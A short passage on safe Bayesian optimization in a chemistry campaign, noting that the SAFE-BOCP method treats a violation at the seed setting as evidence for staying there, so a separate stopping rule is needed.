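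The chemist can detect one of the most serious failures without any of these methods. If her measurements are exact, a single violation at the seed setting proves that her fallback is no longer safe. SAFE-BOCP counts that violation in favor of staying at the seed setting, so she needs a separate rule for stopping the campaign.
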